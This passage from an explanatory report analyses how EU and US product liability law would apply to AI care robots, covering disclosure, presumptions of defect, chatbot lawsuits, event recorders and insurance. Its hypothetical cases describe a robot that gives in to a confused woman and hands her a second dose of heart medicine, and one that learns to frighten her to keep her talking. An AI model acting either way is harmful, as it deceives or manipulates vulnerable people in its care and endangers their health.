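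This argument is weak for a robot that generates its own answers. The advice in *Krone* was unrelated to the paper it was printed on, whereas a robot's words come from its software, and conversation is one of its functions. But the directive does not explicitly make this distinction, so a court will have to settle the question.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires. The expectation is that of the public at large, so the woman's own trust in the robot does not decide the matter. Courts must consider all the circumstances, several of which matter especially in care:

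- how the manufacturer presents the robot, including its instructions;
- how people will foreseeably use it, which includes the predictable behaviour of children;
- the specific needs of its intended users;
- the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale;
- the safety rules that apply to it, and any recall.

A manufacturer could argue that it intended the example robot for adults in general, not for people with dementia. Advertisements aimed at frail older people would weaken that argument. A warning in the manual would not help the manufacturer much, because under the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

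The recitals also state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Recitals guide courts without binding them, but this one makes it hard for a manufacturer to argue that it isn't liable because the robot learned the behaviour by itself.

A court's finding that one product is defective may help many families, because another court may treat others from the same production series as defective without examining each one. The recital on this point refers to life-sustaining medical devices, which people expect to be especially safe. The argument would probably be stronger for a robot that holds someone above a bed than for a talking toy, even if every toy runs identical software.

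### Proving the claim

The injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Most families could not do this without the manufacturer's records, so Article 9 of the directive lets them ask a court to order disclosure once they have presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It may also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, since raw sensor readings would be of little use to a family.

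Under Article 10, the court must presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to disclose;
- the robot violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

If the robot is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove her case even after disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. She does not have to explain how the AI works internally. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

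The threshold for that last rule may vary between countries. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", although the directive does not expressly allow states to change the threshold.

A manufacturer can disclose only the records it has. According to the recitals, a robot that lacks legally required logging equipment is presumed defective, but machinery law does not require most conversations to be recorded. A company could therefore keep no transcripts and have nothing to hand over. The rule on excessive difficulties reduces this advantage, but a judge still needs some evidence that a defect was likely.

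A victim has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to sue normally ends ten years after the robot went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. No contract can exclude or limit the manufacturer's liability to her, even if a relative accepted such terms when setting up the app.

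### Faults that appear after sale

Under the old law, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. Article 11 of the new directive keeps this defence except where the defect is in software, updates or related services under the manufacturer's control, or where the manufacturer failed to supply an update needed for safety.

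A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can send updates. It is also responsible for any update or skill from another firm that it authorised or consented to. Merely making it technically possible to install such software does not count as consent, so the manufacturer could avoid liability if the daughter installed an unapproved skill from the internet. It may also avoid liability if it sent a fix that she never installed.

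### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can still escape liability under the development risk defence by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company cannot rely on its own failure to read the research. If the manufacturer keeps control of the robot after sale, knowledge from those years can also count.

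The defence seems at first to fit learned behaviour well. Suppose the example robot starts giving in to the woman because of an unusual combination of stored notes, a joke she made in March and a model update in May. No tester could have reproduced that history in advance, so a manufacturer could reasonably argue that the defect was undiscoverable.

Liability depends on how generally a court describes the defect. Nobody could have predicted the exact conversation that led to the harm. But if the court describes the defect as a robot giving in to its user about medicines, anyone could have looked for it, because researchers had already shown that stored profiles make models agree with users more often.

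A German ruling from 1995 supports describing the risk in general terms. A bottle of mineral water exploded and injured a child, and the bottler argued that nobody could have detected the hairline crack in that bottle. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the defence because the danger of cracked bottles was well known. A robot manufacturer might argue that its case differs because the bottle had a production fault, whereas a learned habit comes from the robot's design. Even so, a company that knows its product sometimes fails in a certain way cannot claim that each new failure of that kind was unknowable.

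A defect also counts as discoverable even if finding it is expensive. The 300,000 trials needed to find a rare fault may cost a lot, but a company that could have run them in simulation would struggle to prove that the fault was undiscoverable. The defence will probably succeed only for a new kind of failure.

EU member states may abolish the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. A country that wants to abolish it for care robots would have to notify the European Commission, show that the measure serves a public interest and keep it proportionate.

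The case for keeping the defence is that liability cannot make a company more careful about a danger nobody can know of, and it may deter insurers. But the manufacturer chose to sell a robot that learns, and it can spread the cost of an injury over all its customers, which a frail woman cannot do. Dropping the defence for care robots would probably change the outcome of few cases, and it would spare families an expensive argument between experts about what science knew.

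### American law

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and the test for a defective design varies. Many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. California allows either test. Once the injured person shows that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

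A manufacturer may also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. Many states extend this duty to dangers that emerge after sale. A warning to the daughter may protect the company, but courts generally do not accept a warning in place of a safer design the company could reasonably have used.

| Question | EU, under the new directive | United States, in many states |
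|---|---|---|
| What makes a design defective? | It lacks the safety the public may expect | A reasonable safer design existed, or it disappoints consumers' expectations |
| Can the victim see company records? | Yes, after presenting a plausible claim | Yes, usually through broad disclosure before trial |
| Does a third party's fault reduce the award? | No | Often |
| Does psychological harm count without physical injury? | Yes, if medically recognised | Only under restrictive conditions |
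| Who sets the amount? | Usually judges | Often a jury, which may add punitive damages |

American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot's behavior can make it a defective product. In the leading case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, an app with artificial companions. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had begun using the app shortly after he turned 14 and later killed himself. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that strict product liability did not apply because the app was software, not a tangible good.

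In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims against Google and Character.AI proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

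Her distinction is useful but hard to apply to a model. A missing age check is plainly part of the design. A sentence such as "It isn't safe for you to go out" expresses an idea, but it also results from how engineers trained and tuned the model. A court could call almost any harmful sentence either a design fault or an expression.

The judge also allowed a claim against Google as a component manufacturer. Garcia had alleged that Google helped build the underlying model and "substantially participated" in integrating it into the app. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman says the ruling has implications for any company that supplies a language model for someone else's product. A developer that helps a manufacturer tune the example robot would be more exposed to liability than one that only sells access to a general model.

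The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeal court tested the ruling. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, places *Garcia* in a wider trend of courts looking at how software functions, first in social media cases and now in chatbot cases. But settlements keep many of these questions open. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled with two plaintiffs during jury selection in November, ending a test trial over children's mental health.

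More claims are on the way. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October. In an earlier case, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). A care robot that tells a breathless woman to rest could prompt the same accusation.

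Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. That definition would settle the question that *Garcia* left open for software, though courts would still have to decide what makes a conversation defective.

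### When someone else was also at fault

Suppose a care home leaves a resident alone in a transfer robot against the instructions, and a defective sling slips. Under Article 13 of the EU directive, the resident can claim full compensation from the manufacturer despite the home's mistake. The manufacturer may then seek a share from the home under national law.

If the robot was not defective, she has to prove that the home was negligent, for example because it chose an unsuitable robot or failed to train its staff. The directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions do not apply to such a claim. A "not for care use" warning in the manual may hurt the home more than it helps the manufacturer, because foreseeable care use still counts against the manufacturer and ignoring the warning is good evidence that the home was negligent.

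The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have made these claims easier by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk et al., 2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 and that the EU has no general liability regime for AI. The Product Liability Directive fills much of the gap for claims against manufacturers, but it doesn't help a resident whose only claim is against the home.

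The directive allows a court to reduce compensation when the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was at fault. A child is not responsible for his father, so the father's inattention should not reduce the child's compensation. The manufacturer might still demand a contribution from the father, although some countries limit such claims within families. In the United States, many states let a jury assign part of the fault to a parent. If a jury assigned the father 20% of the fault for a $100,000 loss, the manufacturer might owe only $80,000.

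In the EU, the model developer is liable if its model was defective and made the robot defective. It is not liable if it proves that the problem came from the robot's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. If both the developer and the manufacturer are liable, the victim may claim full compensation from either. A manufacturer can agree not to reclaim the money from a small software company, but this does not affect the victim's claim. Developers who release free, open-source models outside any commercial activity are not covered, so a manufacturer that uses such a model is solely liable.

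### Few precedents

No court seems to have published a judgment on an injury caused by a robot like the one in the flat. Few such robots are in use, and companies have good reasons to settle. The nearest cases concern surgical robots, and one shows how hard it can be to prove a defect.

In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, a man sued the manufacturer of a surgical robot that had displayed error messages and stopped working during his prostate operation in 2005. The surgeons finished without it, and he later suffered serious complications. He lost in 2009 because he had no expert evidence that the robot was defective or had caused his injuries, and an appeal court agreed. Under the new EU rules, a court might have treated the error messages as evidence of an obvious malfunction and presumed a defect, but he would still have had to address the possibility that the operation itself caused the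 complications.

The three cases below assume that the manufacturer sold the example robot in early 2027 in an EU country with the new law in force. Each case compares the result there with the likely result in a typical American state.

### The arm strikes the boy

An update raises the arm's top speed near people from 0.4 to 0.6 metres per second because customers complained that the robot is slow. The grandson runs under the arm, which hits him in the chest. He falls against a table and breaks his wrist while his father is on the phone in the next room.

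His parents sue the manufacturer on his behalf, along with the importer if the robot came from outside the EU. The manufacturer points out that 0.6 metres per second is below the contact model's limit of 0.63 for an adult's chest. But in the same model, the update raised the force on a child's chest from about 133 to 200 newtons, above the illustrative limit of 140. No standard sets the 140-newton limit, so the boy cannot rely on a clear violation. However, a visiting child was foreseeable, and the public may expect the arm to be safe around him.

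The most useful records are the log of when the new software arrived, the measured speed and force, and the manufacturer's risk assessment for the update. If the assessment covered only adults, the family's case is strong. The manufacturer cannot defend itself by saying that the fault arose after sale, since it sent the update itself. The manufacturer or its insurer will probably pay in full, because the manufacturer trained the control policy itself and has no separate developer to share the bill.

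An American lawyer could also cite the previous month's software, a tested, working example of a safer alternative design at almost no extra cost. The manufacturer could answer that a slow arm causes other accidents, for instance when people lose patience and reach past it. The manufacturer would probably still lose, but the jury could reduce the award because of the father's phone call.

### The second dose

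Over several months, the robot stores notes that the woman dislikes being corrected. One morning it brings her heart tablets at eight. When she asks for them again at nine, it agrees that she has not had them and brings the box back. She faints and spends a week in hospital.

She can sue both the manufacturer and the model developer. The manufacturer cannot easily argue that the robot only provided information, because it physically handed her the tablets. The robot's ability to learn is relevant to whether it was defective, and the development risk defence is unlikely to succeed because research has already described models that agree too readily. She is hardly at fault for a request she forgot having made, although national law decides how to treat the conduct of someone with dementia.

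Causation is harder to prove, because she might have taken the extra tablet herself. If women like her do this about once a year, and robots running this software hand over an extra dose about once every four years, then without further evidence the chance that the robot was responsible is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%. A log entry showing that the gripper picked up the box at 9:04 would make the robot's responsibility much more likely, especially alongside a count of the remaining tablets and the hospital's blood tests.

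The developer will say that it supplied a general model and that the manufacturer should have added a fixed rule about medicines. The manufacturer will reply that the developer promised a model that resists pressure. Their contract and test reports will determine how they split the cost, but the woman need not wait for them to agree, and the manufacturer will probably pay her first. The manufacturer might also claim a share from the daughter for leaving the tablets within the robot's reach, and even the threat of such a claim could discourage the family from suing.

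In an American court, the lawyer would compare the cost of a safer design with the harm that it would prevent. In invented figures, a lock on the medicine cupboard costs $40. Without it, the robot hands over 0.24 extra doses a year, 2% of which cause an injury that costs $60,000:

0.24 × 0.02 × $60,000 ≈ $290 a year

A jury could easily find the design defective because the lock costs far less than the harm it prevents. This comparison does not require an explanation of how the model learned to give in.

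### Frightened into staying at home

The robot has learned that the woman talks to it longest when she is worried. It often mentions icy pavements, burglars and people who fell and lay undiscovered. She gives up her day centre, stops sleeping well and refuses to open the door to neighbours. After six months, her doctor diagnoses an anxiety disorder.

Without the diagnosis, she has no claim under the EU directive. The manufacturer will argue that the robot's remarks were information, and each one may be true, such as a warning that pavements get icy. Her lawyer will have to show that the defect was the software's pattern of returning to frightening subjects because they prolonged the conversation. If this pattern also violated the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people, the lawyer could ask the court to treat the ban as a safety requirement and presume a defect.

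Dementia can cause the same withdrawal and anxiety, so the manufacturer has a plausible alternative explanation. The best evidence would be records of six months of conversations, compared with the dates on which she stopped going out. Records of the company's experiments on what keeps users talking could be even more important. If the company kept neither, her family would have to rely on the day centre's attendance lists, the doctor's notes and what her neighbours remember.

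She will probably receive little or nothing, even if she is right. Her financial losses are small and compensation for suffering depends on national law, so an expensive case against a large company makes little sense. Suing could be worthwhile if many users did it together. In the United States, she would face stricter rules on psychological harm without physical injury, and the company would invoke free speech. A state attorney general suing over unfair business practices might have a better chance, because they would not have to prove what made one woman ill.

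### Event recorders

In each of these cases, a few minutes of the robot's records could matter more than any legal presumption. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots with the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal states so that investigators could work out what happened and why. Winfield and colleagues later drafted an open standard for such recorders in social robots.

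Most of this data takes little storage on a home robot. Twenty joint and force readings of four bytes each, stored 100 times a second, come to about 0.7 gigabytes a day, or 250 gigabytes a year. Video at two megabits per second would add nearly eight terabytes a year. The robot could instead keep two minutes of video around each unexpected contact, fall or delivery of medicine, at 30 megabytes per event.

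Recording events this way would work well for the boy's injury and the second dose, but not for the woman's growing fear, because no single event would trigger the recorder. To capture her fear, the robot would need to store long conversations, which would seriously reduce her privacy. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the recordings, delete them after a year, and require both her consent and an independent person's approval to open them.

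A recorder also cannot fully explain a trained model's behaviour. It can show that the person detector reported an empty floor, but not why it missed a child. If the recorder stores the exact software version and the camera image, engineers can rerun the model on that image and test what changes the result. A language model's explanations of its own actions are less reliable, and a court should not treat them as a record of the cause.

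The manufacturer should not be the only one with the data, since a company facing a claim has an interest in which records survive. Until the law settles this, the daughter should write to the manufacturer immediately after an accident and ask it to preserve all records. She should also refuse updates until someone has copied the robot's memory. EU data protection law also lets her mother request a copy of her own data without suing.

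### Insurance

Product liability insurance usually pays claims for harm caused by care robots, but the EU Product Liability Directive does not require manufacturers to have it. EU medical device law does require manufacturers to have enough financial cover for potential claims. This requirement applies to the manufacturer of a transfer robot, which is a medical device, but not to the manufacturer of a fetching robot, which is not.

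Existing insurance policies may not cover the new risks. Reed Smith advises companies to check how their policies treat software, lost data and medically recognised psychological injury, all of which the directive covers. The definition of bodily injury in many American policies may exclude anxiety without a physical injury. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. With such a clause, a manufacturer might be insured for the blow to the boy but not for the second dose.

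Some American companies sell specialist insurance to robotics businesses. In 2025, Chinese insurers began selling policies for humanoids that cover damage to the robot and injuries to other people. Other AI policies pay a business when a model performs worse than promised, but they do not compensate an injured resident. A care home should ask whether a policy covers injuries to the people in its care and whether it still applies after an update.

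Software updates are difficult to insure because one mistake can injure people in many homes at once. Suppose a faulty update reaches 10,000 robots and injures 50 people, who each claim €100,000, for a total of €5 million. Many policies treat all injuries from the same defect as one event, so if the limit is €2 million per event, the manufacturer must pay the other €3 million. If the manufacturer had first sent the update to 1% of homes and noticed the fault there, the expected number of injuries would have been less than one. Insurers therefore have a strong reason to require staged releases, even where the law does not.

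If the manufacturer cannot pay, the importer may have to compensate the victim if the robot was made outside the EU, and a developer may have to if its model was defective. If the robot was made in the EU and the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, there may be nobody left to sue. The directive allows states to set up compensation schemes for such victims but does not require them to.
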